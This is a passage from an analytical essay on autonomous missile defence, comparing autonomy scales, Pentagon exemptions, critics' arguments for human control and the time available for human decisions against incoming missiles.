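Some signs suggest that officials want looser rules. An earlier Pentagon order required AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models and, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, implied that the department would reassess its previous restraints. Congress is considering its own rules.

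### Other ways to grade autonomy

The oldest well-known scale of automation has ten levels and comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), by the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank. At the first level, the person does everything. At the fifth, the computer suggests an action and carries it out if the person approves, which is roughly how Patriot works in semi-automatic mode. At the sixth, the computer acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time, as Patriot does in automatic mode. From the seventh level up, the computer acts first, and the levels differ in whether it then informs anyone. At the tenth, it acts without any human involvement.

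The scale describes how people and computers share a task but does not specify which level is right. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens took up that question in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). They proposed grading separately how a system gathers information, analyses it, chooses an action and carries it out. They were generally wary of highly automated decisions where errors have serious consequences, but made an exception where people can't respond in time, such as when a nuclear reactor lowers its control rods automatically after detecting a serious fault. Supporters of autonomous interception make much the same argument. However, a mistaken interception can do much more harm than a needless reactor shutdown, which mostly wastes money and causes inconvenience.

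Daniele Amoroso, a lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher, offer a stricter scheme in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021). They use a five-level scale adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

1. A person finds and chooses the target.
2. The computer offers a list, and a person chooses from it.
3. The computer chooses, and a person must approve.
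4. The computer chooses, and a supervisor can stop the attack.
5. The computer chooses and attacks with no further human involvement.

The stricter levels apply by default, because nobody can be sure how an autonomous weapon will behave in unfamiliar conditions. States may allow less control only for uses listed in an international agreement. For each exception, they would have to be satisfied that a person can still prevent an unlawful attack, that someone remains answerable for it, and that humans still make the decisions that affect people's lives and property. Amoroso and Tamburrini have in mind exceptions such as supervised defences against incoming munitions, which they place at the fourth level.

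Their scheme and the Pentagon's thus nearly agree about a gun like Phalanx, but they differ over weapons that are not on the list. Three American officials can approve such a weapon under the Pentagon's directive, whereas Amoroso and Tamburrini would keep it under strict human control until states agree otherwise, which could take many years at the pace of arms control talks. Supporters of missile defence would object that an enemy could attack before then. Amoroso and Tamburrini would have to answer that supervised defences are good enough in the meantime. Their scheme can't establish that, because it depends on how much time operators have to react and how many missiles arrive at once.

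Some proposals try to make the assessment more thorough without prescribing a level of autonomy. In *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (2021), CNA, a research organisation that works closely with the US Navy, sorted several hundred risk elements under thirteen headings. These include the presence of protected people and objects, the duration and geographical extent of the mission, the adequacy of testing, and whether autonomy is necessary at all. Under the last heading, planners would have to defend the claim that a person is too slow. A long checklist helps officials catch things they might forget, but it is less useful for deciding how many bad answers are too many.

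Under a proposal published by INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, anyone who calls an AI system autonomous should first specify which of its functions are autonomous, how far that autonomy extends, and how operators will apply the limits in practice. For Golden Dome, this would mean separate descriptions for detecting a missile, identifying it, assigning an interceptor and firing. Guetlein's reference to "more and more automation" does not include these details.

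Britain's policy on military AI, JSP 936 (2024), covers everything from office software to weapons. Project teams must assess the ethical risks of their systems, and more senior people must approve the riskier projects. The risk determines who must take responsibility, much as in the Pentagon's review, but the British policy isn't built around a list of exempt weapons. An earlier British policy statement, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets. Under the statement, this might mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its limits in advance. Britain could therefore, in principle, accept an interceptor that nobody supervises during the battle.

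### A ship's gun, a base laser and an orbital interceptor

Three examples show how far the exemption for supervised defence extends: a Phalanx gun firing at an anti-ship missile, Michael's laser defending a base against drones, and an orbital interceptor of the kind Porter describes, with no person in or on the loop.

| Condition | Ship's gun | Base laser | Orbital interceptor |
|---|---|---|---|
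| An operator can stop it in time | Yes, by design | Only with someone on watch | No |
| The target is equipment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The defence is local | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| The attack is time-critical or a saturation attack | Yes | Yes, for a swarm | Yes |
| It protects an installation or craft with people in it | Yes | Yes | Often unknown when it fires |
| **Pentagon senior review** | Not needed | Not needed if supervised | Needed |
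| **Amoroso and Tamburrini's level** | 4 | 4 if supervised, otherwise 5 | 5 |

The Phalanx gun is an easy case for the definition of a supervised weapon, and the drafters clearly had weapons like it in mind. But "supervised" overstates the operator's control. At its full rate, Phalanx fires about 150 rounds in the two seconds that an alert sailor might need to notice a mistake and react. A weapon meets the definition if its designers gave the operator a way to intervene before the damage becomes unacceptable, and over open sea Phalanx probably does.

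Michael's soldiers were asleep when the drones came, so it matters whether a laser "designed" for supervision must have someone on watch. The more natural reading is that it must. A lawyer might argue that a stop button is enough even when nobody is near it, but that would make the condition pointless. Since the 2023 change, the person on watch could be at another base and could perhaps look after several lasers at once, so the Pentagon could meet Michael's need without giving up supervision.

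A single drone circling slowly to take photographs is not a saturation attack or obviously a time-critical one, so officials might turn to the exemption for non-lethal, non-kinetic force, which requires no supervisor. A jammer would qualify, but a laser that burns through a drone and sends the wreckage falling onto whatever is below is much harder to call non-lethal. The directive does not define "non-lethal" or "non-kinetic".

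Recent orders have made it harder for officials to delay such weapons. In a September 2026 memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the authorities handling counter-drone requests to treat delay as an operational risk (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). A corrected version in November requires them to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a central task force (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The orders cover counter-drone equipment generally and don't rewrite the exemptions. A sound tiering rule would have officials weigh and record both the harm from failing to fire and the harm from firing wrongly.

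The orbital interceptor fails the exemption's first condition because it has no supervisor. Adding one might not be enough, because destroying a missile over China to protect the United States would not naturally be called "local defense". The Pentagon might reply that the 2023 text allows networked defence from a distance, but that text still refers to installations with personnel, which ordinarily means places like bases, not a whole country. An interceptor that fires while the missile's motor is still burning may also have to fire before anyone knows whether the missile is heading for a base, a city or the sea.

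The other exemptions don't help much. The one for uncrewed vehicles might cover an interceptor defending itself or another satellite, if a satellite counts as a vehicle, but it too requires a supervisor. The one for non-kinetic force doesn't apply to a weapon that destroys its target by collision.

The semi-autonomous exemption is more promising because it allows an operator to select a whole "specific target group" at once. If an operator saw forty missiles rise from a known field and ordered the system to engage that salvo, the interceptors might count as semi-autonomous even though software assigned each of them a missile. The group would have to stay identifiable, and Just Security raises a similar difficulty with a tank formation that scatters before the attacking drones arrive. The interceptors would also lose the exemption if they had an autonomous mode for use when communications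 failed, a mode Porter considers essential.

It is also hard to decide what counts as the weapon. In Golden Dome, a command network on the ground or spread across many satellites may choose the target, while each interceptor only flies where the network sends it. CSIS argues that the whole kill chain should itself count as a weapon system. Reviewing only the interceptor would miss the software that selects targets.

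The directive therefore does not forbid an unsupervised orbital interceptor, but it would require senior review before development and again before fielding, or a waiver. The reviewers would have to be satisfied that firing rules written in advance amount to appropriate human judgment, and that a weapon that circles the Earth will fire only within the area and period its commander intended. Amoroso and Tamburrini would put it at their fifth level, where it would need an exception that no group of states has agreed to. The Pentagon could also use the overdue revision to add an exemption for space-based missile defence, and the president's order does not prevent this.

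## The case for keeping a person in control

Critics of autonomous weapons raise four objections, all of which apply to an orbital interceptor with no supervisor. They argue that the law of war requires people to make certain judgments, that a machine should not decide to kill anyone, that nobody may be answerable when a weapon attacks something unexpected, and that today's AI is too unreliable to trust with the decision to fire. Better software could eventually resolve the objection about reliability, but it would not satisfy those who think a machine should never decide to kill.

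Four organisations have published versions of this case. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and Human Rights Watch both want a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and restricts the rest. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to guarantee people a minimum time to decide. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI in fully autonomous weapons. All four make some allowance for missile defence, so the disagreement over interception is narrower than it appears in public debate.

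### What the critics mean by control

Most campaigners ask for "meaningful human control", a phrase that has succeeded partly because it is vague. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) said its "constructive ambiguity" makes it easier for states to talk to one another. Article 36, a British group that helped popularise the phrase, told diplomats that such terms are shorthand and need more specific obligations to give them substance, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*.

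Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) applied the phrase "meaningful human control" to choosing and attacking targets, and called for control over each attack and over the operation as a whole. Docherty's *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2020), a paper for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, divided the idea into three components. Operators must understand the weapon and its surroundings and have time to think. The weapon must be predictable and let a person step in. There must also be limits on where and when it operates and what it can attack. Merely switching the weapon on would not be enough. Because control depends on a combination of these components, tight limits might partly make up for a short time to think.

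At UN talks in May 2025, Human Rights Watch (2025) accepted that human control need not be absolute. But it said people should exercise it "at the time of attack, not long before", and that the value of a kill switch depends on how much time the operator has to use it.

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) emphasises "context-specific human judgement" by the people who plan, order or carry out an attack. In an earlier submission to the UN Secretary-General, the ICRC said that the law does not always require direct control over a weapon but does require control over its effects. On this view, a commander can exercise much of that control before the battle by limiting what the weapon could hit.

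To put a number on part of the standard, Americans for Responsible Innovation asks Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and some defences would be exempt. The group reports that people can barely grasp a situation in less than three seconds and gain little after about seven. Its evidence includes a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars, whose situation is only loosely comparable to a missile crew's. The group also says that an operator cannot properly check the machine when a whole engagement lasts ten seconds or less, and describes five seconds as a bare minimum. In Michael's 90 seconds, one operator could make at most 18 five-second decisions, even if detecting the missiles and flying interceptors to them took no time.

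Anthropic has not adopted the phrase in its public statements on the dispute. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defined fully autonomous weapons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely". He asked for "proper oversight" without specifying how much.

The American government prefers the word "judgment" to "control". A Pentagon official told campaigners in 2023 that the department had deleted "control" from part of its directive because people kept asking what it meant. Human Rights Watch replied that "control" is the better word because it covers both the thinking and the physical act of intervening. The difference matters for interceptors, because an officer who writes sensible firing rules in peacetime has exercised judgment but may be unable to stop a particular shot. Human Rights Watch's *US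 Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) warned that a Pentagon memorandum on AI from January had apparently dropped even the requirement for appropriate judgment, although the published 2023 directive still contains it.

### Judgments the law leaves to people

The law of war requires distinction, proportionality and precaution. Distinction means attacking only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm its planners expect would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution means doing everything feasible to check the target, reduce civilian harm and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. These rules apply to interceptions too, because Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions defines violence against an enemy as an attack even when its purpose is defensive. The United States has not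 ratified the protocol but accepts the basic rules as binding.

The ICRC argues that the person who activates an autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly what it will hit, or when or where, because the weapon reacts when its sensors detect something that fits a stored profile, such as a certain speed, shape or heat. To comply with the law, that person has to judge in advance every strike the weapon might make, across the whole area and time it is active, and allow for any foreseeable changes. The ICRC thinks this is possible only under strict limits that leave few possible outcomes.

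It is much easier to judge whether an incoming missile is a lawful target, because missiles are military objectives "by nature", as are other weapons, military radars and warships. A missile doesn't change its status in flight, whereas a civilian lorry that an army has borrowed to carry troops becomes a civilian object again when the army gives it back. A captain who switches on a Phalanx gun in empty ocean can also foresee nearly everything it might shoot at.

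The captain has much more to foresee if an airliner could stray into range or wreckage could fall on a town. The duty to call off an unlawful attack also continues after the weapon is active. The ICRC says instructions issued in advance are not sufficient precautions on their own. This counts against Porter's design, in which nobody can intervene once the battle starts.

Supporters of autonomy can reply that the law requires only feasible precautions, meaning those that are practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. On this view, failing to check a target is not a breach if nobody could have checked it in time. In *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), Human Rights Watch answers this defence by arguing that an army should not create its own time pressure and then use it as an excuse. The briefing covers AI that recommends targets but not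 autonomous weapons, though the ICRC makes much the same point about them. If a slower weapon would have let a person prevent civilian harm, the rules may require the commander to choose it.

This argument is weaker against missile defence because the enemy sets most of the deadline. It is stronger when the defenders can choose when to intercept. Suppose they could destroy a missile soon after launch with no human check, or wait for a later layer of defence, which would give a person time to check. The law might favour waiting if the later shot were about as likely to succeed. If waiting made it much more likely that a warhead would reach a city, the commander could lawfully take that into account.

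### Machines that decide to kill

According to Human Rights Watch's 2016 memorandum, a decision to take a life requires "prudential judgment", the ability to apply broad principles and past experience to a particular case. It also requires some capacity for empathy, which can restrain people from killing. On this view, a machine that kills people violates their dignity, even when the law would have allowed a soldier to kill them, because it does not understand the value of a life or its loss. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) adds that autonomous weapons would reduce people to data points. Greater accuracy would not resolve these objections, so Docherty would ban autonomous weapons that target people even if they were under meaningful human control.

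One could reply that human soldiers often kill without empathy or much judgment. Human Rights Watch concedes that people violate rights, sometimes egregiously, but says they can also respect rights and understand the consequences of violating them. This disagreement matters a great deal for drones that hunt infantry.

The case for keeping a person in control hardly applies to shooting down a missile with nobody aboard. The people underneath are at risk, and they could die while someone deliberates. Human Rights Watch itself quotes Christof Heyns, then a UN special rapporteur, who objected to losing a moment of deliberation "in those cases where it may be feasible". In missile defence, there may be no time for it. Existing treaties also protect people more strictly than objects. The ICRC points out that states have banned anti-personnel mines but not anti-vehicle mines, and blinding lasers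 but not lasers that damage equipment.

Missile defence can involve deciding who lives, because if there are more missiles than interceptors, the computer's ranking determines which places go undefended. People can set the priorities beforehand, for example by putting cities ahead of airfields, and the machine then applies their choice. This is reasonable as long as the attack resembles those the planners had in mind.

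### Who answers for a mistake

Human Rights Watch argues that an autonomous weapon could leave nobody criminally responsible for an unlawful attack. A machine has no intentions, and punishment would mean nothing to it. The operator did not choose the target, so a court could not easily treat the attack as the operator's own act. Commanders can be liable for their subordinates' crimes only if they could have prevented or punished them, but a commander cannot punish a machine and may have had no chance to stop it. In its 2025 report, Human Rights Watch says there are also obstacles to holding programmers and developers responsible under civil law.

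The Pentagon replies that commanders remain responsible. Its 2023 directive requires the people who authorise, direct or operate an autonomous weapon to use appropriate care and obey the law of war. It also repeats the department's 2020 principles for AI, under which personnel remain responsible for the systems they use. The ICRC agrees that a person always decides to launch the weapon and remains accountable for judging whether the attack is lawful. Its paper leaves out the difficulty of enforcing this accountability.

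The Pentagon's answer identifies who ought to be responsible, but it doesn't show that a court could convict anyone. War crimes generally require intent, knowledge or at least recklessness, and a commander who used an approved weapon as instructed might have had none of these. A human crew that makes an honest mistake often has none of them either, so this gap in criminal liability is not unique to machines. In either case, the country is responsible under international law for what its armed forces do.

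Autonomy makes the problem worse by spreading the decision among more people. A ship's captain chooses the gun's mode and knows roughly what is nearby. With a network of orbital interceptors, one group may write the firing rules, another may test them, senior officials may approve them, and a commander may switch the system on months later without understanding all the rules. Human Rights Watch proposes making it a crime to use a weapon without meaningful human control, whether or not it caused an unlawful attack. Prosecutors would then have to show that control was missing, but would not have to show that the commander had foreseen a particular mistake.

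A person's involvement doesn't always make responsibility clear. Americans for Responsible Innovation describes a second Patriot accident in 2003, which happened despite the new precaution of keeping launchers on standby. A tactical director who had not decided to fire ordered the launchers to ready status, intending only to prepare, and this set off an automatic engagement that destroyed an American fighter. The director either did not know that the order would have this effect or had forgotten.

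### Whether the technology is ready

Anthropic's objection is the most limited of the four. Amodei wrote in February 2026 that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that frontier AI systems were not reliable enough to power them and the necessary guardrails did not yet exist. He said the company had offered to work with the Pentagon to improve their reliability. The next day, Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) warned that using current models in fully autonomous weapons would endanger American troops and civilians.

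Neither statement includes an error rate or a standard for how reliable a model would have to be. The claim was also about the models of early 2026, so anyone who accepted it then would have to reassess it with each new generation. It concerned general-purpose models such as Claude, whereas a missile defence would more probably use specialised software to identify a warhead in sensor data. A general-purpose model might still help to plan or coordinate the battle.

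An argument from Americans for Responsible Innovation applies more directly to interception because it covers machine learning in general. Patriot and Aegis follow rules that engineers wrote, so after an accident the engineers can trace why the system fired. A machine-learning system derives its own rules from examples, and when conditions differ from those examples it may give a confident wrong answer without any warning to the operator. The group cites Maven, the Pentagon's image-analysis system, which was first trained on pictures from the Middle East and was of little use for following refugees in Ukraine until the military added new images. An enemy can also cause such errors by corrupting the training data or altering an object's appearance. Researchers have used a few pieces of tape to make image-recognition software read a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

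In some ways the sky is easier for such software than a city, because it contains fewer objects and a coasting warhead follows well-understood physics. But nobody has recordings of a full-scale Chinese missile attack, so engineers would have to rely heavily on tests and simulations. Human Rights Watch warns in a 2026 briefing that these give only a partial picture of how an AI system performs and fails. The enemy would also design decoys to defeat whatever the software had learned.

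Even if this criticism is right, it does not always support putting a person in the loop. A human supervisor helps only if they know or notice something the machine has missed, such as a late change to an airline's route. If the problem is a cloud of decoys that people cannot tell apart either, requiring a person's approval mostly adds delay. The remedy would then be better sensors, more interceptors or a decision not to field the weapon.

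### What the critics would allow

Docherty, who also works for Human Rights Watch, wrote that the treaty it and other campaigners want would probably not restrict Israel's Iron Dome or the American Phalanx. The treaty would cover both systems because they use sensors to find and attack targets, but they operate within tight limits in fairly controlled surroundings, target munitions and give a person a chance to override them. Docherty concluded that they seem to be under meaningful human control. Human Rights Watch has also said that the Pentagon's exemption for defences against time-critical or saturation attacks "may be legitimate".

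The ICRC describes such defences as established practice. It says armies mostly use today's autonomous weapons against targets such as missiles, radars and warships, usually where there are no civilians, and that almost all have an operator who can intervene. It does not think these limits solve every problem, but its proposed treaty is largely an attempt to make them binding.

Americans for Responsible Innovation would exempt time-critical defences from its five-second rule where any delay would defeat their purpose. In *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, Albergotti (2026) quoted an Anthropic spokesman who said that every version of the contract language the company proposed would also have permitted missile defence. Albergotti also reported that Amodei had told the Pentagon that Claude could be used to automate missile defence.

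The Pentagon's public position was also less extreme than the dispute made it seem. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote in February 2026 that the department did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, Security Management reported. Michael's scenarios and Porter's design fit that statement less well than Phalanx does.

### Where the two sides still disagree

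Four questions remain even if everyone accepts supervised defences that fire only at missiles.

| Question | ICRC | Human Rights Watch | Americans for Responsible Innovation | Anthropic's public statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firing without a supervisor | Only if supervision is not feasible and the weapon can disable itself | Not without meaningful human control | Possibly, if the defence is time-critical | Not settled for missile defence |
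| Crewed military aircraft | Possible within its other limits | Unclear | Five-second rule, unless exempt | Not addressed |
| Wide areas and long periods | Strict limits | Limits | No specific limit | Not addressed |
| Learned software | Ban if users cannot predict or explain its effects | Ban if too complex to understand | Certification before purchase | Current frontier models not reliable enough |

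The ICRC calls for human control of weapons but allows some flexibility on supervision. Its proposed treaty would require an operator who can intervene "to the maximum extent feasible". Where that isn't feasible, the weapon must be able to destroy or disable itself. There is a precedent in the Hague Convention of 1907, which requires drifting contact mines to become harmless within an hour of leaving the control of whoever laid them. An orbital interceptor could have a similar timer that started when it lost contact with its operators. Porter wants interceptors to keep fighting after losing contact, so the timer would have to last long enough for the expected attack. Human Rights Watch would probably still object, because the last exercise of human control would have come before the particular attack.

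Crewed aircraft are a harder case than missiles because the moral objection to machines killing people applies to them. The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that target people directly, but it lists fighter jets among the objects that are military by nature, so its proposal leaves room for a machine to shoot one down. The pilot could be killed just as a soldier targeted on foot could. Docherty's argument for accepting Phalanx covers only its use against missiles, but the gun can also fire at aircraft. A military could meet much of the objection by letting the computer fire without approval only at tracks that behave like missiles and requiring approval for anything that might have a crew, though the Pentagon's exemption does not require this.

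The size of the area matters because the commander must foresee everything the weapon might hit. A ship's gun covers a few kilometres, but a fleet of orbital interceptors passes over most of the world and could stay active for years. During that time, countries will launch satellites and astronauts on rockets that look much like missiles while their motors burn. The ICRC would limit the area, the duration and the number of engagements, and would confine autonomous weapons to places without civilians or civilian objects. Applied literally, the last condition could rule out low orbit, where there are thousands of commercial satellites. Supporters could meet the other conditions more easily by keeping the interceptors inactive until a commander enabled them against launches from a named region for a limited time. That would require some warning of the attack and a working link to the interceptors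 when it began.

The dispute over learned software depends partly on the kind of learning. The ICRC's clearest example of an unlawful weapon is one whose behaviour can change after activation, which it compares to firing blind. Engineers can avoid this by freezing the software before deployment, although they may still be unable to explain its decisions. Docherty proposes a broader ban, giving weapons "that apply force based on machine learning" as an example. Supporters of learned software might answer that it could classify objects while fixed rules limited where and when the system could fire. This would limit the harm from a misclassification, but it would not protect an airliner inside the permitted area if the software classified it as a missile.

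## How much time an incoming missile leaves for a human decision

Supporters of autonomous interception say that people are too slow. Critics who want a guaranteed minimum time for each decision assume that some time is usually available. Who is right depends on when the defenders first detect the missile, where they plan to intercept it and how many others arrive with it. For a single missile, simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the time available for a decision. The result ranges from several minutes to a negative figure, which means that the defenders detected the missile too late to intercept it where they planned.

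### Working out the deadline

Suppose a missile flies straight at a battery at speed *v_m*. The radar first sees it at distance *D*, and the defenders want to hit it at distance *R*. The missile takes (*D* − *R*)/*v_m* to reach the point of interception. An interceptor with speed *v_i* needs *R*/*v_i* to get there, so it must leave that much earlier. The system also spends some time, *t_track*, forming a track good enough to fire on. The time left for a decision is

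*t* = (*D* − *R*)/*v_m* − *R*/*v_i* − *t_track*.

If *t* is negative, even an instant decision comes too late. The formula treats both speeds as constant and ignores the time an order takes to reach the launcher.

For a radar on land or on a ship, the curve of the Earth limits *D*. A radar at height *h1* can see a missile at height *h2*, both in metres, out to about

4.12(√*h1* + √*h2*) kilometres.

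The factor of 4.12 allows for air bending radar beams slightly downwards. For a straight beam the factor would be 3.57, which gives the common figure of about 700 kilometres for an object 40 kilometres up. The true limit for a high-flying missile lies between the two, because the thin air at that height bends the beam very little. A weak radar may not detect a missile that far away.

### Three illustrative cases

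The cases below use round numbers to show the size of the problem and do not describe particular weapons. The last row leaves out tracking time.

| | Glider at Mach 8, 30 km up | Sea-skimming missile at Mach 2.5 | Missile with a three-minute boost phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| First detection | 730 km away | 31 km away | 30 seconds after launch |
| Missile's speed | 2.4 km/s | 0.85 km/s | Not needed: the deadline is the end of the boost phase |
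| Point of interception | 40 km from the battery | 8 km from the ship | 500 km from an orbiting interceptor |
| Interceptor's speed | 1.8 km/s | 1.36 km/s | 4 km/s |
| Interceptor's flight time | 22 seconds | 6 seconds | 125 seconds |
| **Time left before tracking** | **About 4 minutes 25 seconds** | **About 21 seconds** | **About 25 seconds** |

The glider's four minutes are close to a best case. Wright and Tracy (2023), in *Hypersonic Weapons*, estimate that the newest Patriot interceptor flies at about 1.8 kilometres a second and can defend an area a few tens of kilometres in radius, which fits the inputs here. But they also estimate that ground radars can detect such gliders at about 400 kilometres or more, and detection at 400 kilometres leaves just over two minutes. The glider slows as it dives through thicker air, which adds a few seconds.

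DIACC's *Hypersonic Aircraft*, an article for a conference of air force chiefs in Dubai, gives a similar result for a Russian 3M22 missile flying at an altitude of 20 kilometres. The missile would come into a radar's view at 582 kilometres, as the horizon formula predicts, and pass overhead 3 minutes 32 seconds later. In that time the defenders would have to track it, decide whether to fire, and get an interceptor to it.

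The sea-skimming missile is much slower than the glider but allows far less time, because it stays below the horizon until it is close. The 31-kilometre figure assumes a radar 20 metres above the water and a missile at 9 metres. If forming a track takes five seconds, about 16 seconds remain, which is enough for a practised yes or no but not for an investigation. Letting the missile come closer gives the crew about two more seconds per kilometre. Waiting to use a gun until the missile is 1.5 kilometres away leaves about 33 seconds, including the time needed to form a track, but if the gun misses, the missile hits the ship less than two seconds later.

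The boost-phase case needs a different calculation because the missile is not flying towards the interceptor. The time left for a decision is the length of the boost phase, minus the time before detection and the interceptor's flight time. The 500 kilometres are measured from where the orbiting platform would have been at the moment of impact, since the platform keeps moving.

More detailed timings eliminate the half-minute for a decision in this case. The main public source for them is the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study of defence against North Korean missiles. Its panel expects modern sensors to detect a solid-fuel missile about 30 seconds after launch and to need another 15 seconds to work out where to aim, which leaves 10 seconds for a decision. An interceptor accelerating at ten times the force of gravity takes about 40 seconds to reach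 4 kilometres a second. This adds about 20 seconds to its flight and makes the time left for a decision negative.

North Korea's solid-fuel Hwasong-18 is even harder to intercept. In the panel's model, it burns for about 170 seconds, and an orbital interceptor would have to hit it within 165 seconds of launch. The earliest useful firing time is 45 seconds after launch, which leaves 120 seconds for a flight that takes at least 125. Even an autonomous system would miss, so the defence would need a closer interceptor.

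Liquid fuel burns more slowly. The Hwasong-15 burns for 289 seconds, and an interceptor could hit it as late as 285 seconds if the defence gave up on protecting Alaska and the northern cities. The defence could first usefully fire at 65 seconds. An interceptor 500 kilometres away would then have over a minute to spare, even allowing for its acceleration. The same orbital weapon might therefore leave time for a human decision against the Hwasong-15 but not against a faster-burning North Korean missile.

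### What half a minute costs

A defender can't count on having an interceptor 500 kilometres away, because its distance at the moment of launch depends on how many are in orbit. The time for a decision therefore depends partly on how many interceptors a country buys. The American Physical Society panel estimated the minimum number needed with no decision time, which it describes as firing "almost automatically", and the minimum needed with 30 seconds to decide.

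| Attack | No decision time | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| One liquid-fuel missile | 400 | 500 |
| Ten liquid-fuel missiles | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| One solid-fuel missile | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten solid-fuel missiles | 16,000 | 36,000 |

Michael's figure of 90 seconds helps explain why the number of interceptors needed rises so steeply. At 4 kilometres a second, an interceptor can travel at most 360 kilometres in that time, or 240 if someone spends 30 seconds deciding. Reducing the radius by a third leaves each interceptor covering four-ninths of the area, so covering the same ground takes 2.25 times as many. The panel's figures for solid-fuel missiles rise by the same factor.

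At the panel's prices, each interceptor would cost roughly $19 million to $32 million to build and launch. Allowing half a minute for a decision would therefore add about $30 billion to $50 billion to the cost of a defence against ten liquid-fuel missiles, and about $400 billion to $650 billion against ten solid-fuel ones. Cheaper commercial launches might reduce this, though the panel was unsure whether a weapons programme could benefit from the savings. The estimates are optimistic because they assume that every interceptor works and the enemy uses no countermeasures.

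For liquid-fuel missiles, the claim that people are too slow is partly about money, because a defence system that left time for people to decide would cost more. For solid-fuel missiles, the extra cost is so large that the claim is true for most practical purposes. The panel's "decision time" covers any checks made after the first estimate of the missile's path, such as whether the launch is a trick or what type of missile it is. Software could do some of these checks.

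Software could also save seconds that a person could use to decide. The American Physical Society's *Technical information regarding the ICBM intercept calculations* (2025), a supplement to the study, says better sensors and machine learning might produce an aiming point sooner, but that nobody has yet measured the gain.

### Sensors, speed and manoeuvre

Raising the sensor can help a person decide in time more than speeding up their reactions can. A radar on an aircraft at 9,000 metres has a horizon of about 400 kilometres for the sea-skimming missile. If the radar could distinguish such a small object from the waves at that distance, the crew would have more than seven minutes instead of 21 seconds.

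Satellites can help in the same way against gliders, which disappear from view between launch and the final part of their flight, according to Scientific American's *Hypersonic Weapons Can’t Hide from New Eyes in Space*. If new satellites could track the glider in the example while it was still 2,000 kilometres away, defenders would have about 13 minutes.

Sources disagree about how much defenders need those satellites. Air University (2026), the US Air Force's centre for military education, argues that gliders cross between radars' fields of view too quickly for surface or airborne radars to track them continuously. In an online supplement, Wright and Tracy reply in effect that a local defence doesn't need a continuous track, because a radar near the target detects the glider soon enough to fire, and a radar on another ship further forward can give the crew an earlier start. They favour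 faster interceptors. The two views can both be right, because Air University is discussing tracking a glider across an ocean, while Wright and Tracy are discussing the defence of a ship or a base. The satellites matter more for human control than Wright and Tracy's argument suggests, since the extra minutes may make a defence safer even if it can intercept the glider without them.

Faster interceptors add little decision time at short range. Doubling the Patriot interceptor's speed would save 11 seconds in the glider case. Raising an orbital interceptor's speed from 4 to 5 kilometres a second would save 25 seconds over 500 kilometres, but it would also make each interceptor about 40 per cent heavier, according to the simplest form of the rocket equation.

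A missile's speed near its target also affects whether an interceptor can hit it. The interceptor must be able to turn two to three times as hard as a dodging missile, and Wright and Tracy calculate that it therefore needs to be at least about as fast. The newest Patriot interceptor flies at about Mach 6. A glider that starts its dive above about Mach 10 would stay faster than that for much of the way down and could probably evade the interceptor, so removing the human decision would gain nothing.

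Gliders turn more slowly than many people assume. Wright told Air & Space Forces Magazine that one flying at Mach 15 would need seven minutes to turn 30 degrees. But a small turn can still confuse the defence. A five-degree change of course 1,000 kilometres out moves the glider's destination by almost 90 kilometres, which is further than a Patriot battery can protect. Defenders may have ten minutes' warning of a missile but learn which battery should fire only in the last two or three.

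### Many missiles at once

Suppose tracking takes 30 seconds in the glider case, leaving just under four minutes. A crew that spends half a minute on each missile can deal with seven before the deadline. If forty arrive together, the other 33 will get no decision. The crew could handle all forty if they arrived five minutes apart, so an attacker has a strong reason to send them together.

More crews would shorten the queue, but they could not decide independently. Which interceptor should take which missile is known as the weapon-target assignment problem. Let *V_j* be the loss if missile *j* gets through, and *p_ij* the probability that interceptor *i* would destroy it. Let *x_ij* be 1 if the defence sends interceptor *i* at missile *j*, and 0 if not. Each interceptor can go after only one missile. The aim is to choose the pairings that minimise

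expected loss = Σ_j *V_j* × Π_i (1 − *p_ij* *x_ij*).

The product is the chance that a missile survives everything sent at it, and the sum is the total expected loss from all the missiles.

The best target for one interceptor depends on what the others can hit. In a small example, missile A is heading for a city, where it would do 10 units of harm, and missile B for an airfield, where it would do 6. Interceptor 1 has a 90 per cent chance of stopping A and an 80 per cent chance of stopping B. Interceptor 2 has an 80 per cent chance of stopping A and cannot reach B. A crew considering only the city would fire interceptor 1 at A because it has the better chance. Interceptor 2 could then only back it up, and B would get through, for an expected loss of 6.2 units. Firing interceptor 2 at A and interceptor 1 at B reduces the expected loss to 3.2.

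If an operator vetoes interceptor 2's shot, interceptor 1 should switch from the missile heading for the airfield to the one heading for the city, even though nobody questioned its original shot. An operator who approves or rejects shots one at a time therefore changes which missiles the other interceptors should target, probably without seeing how.

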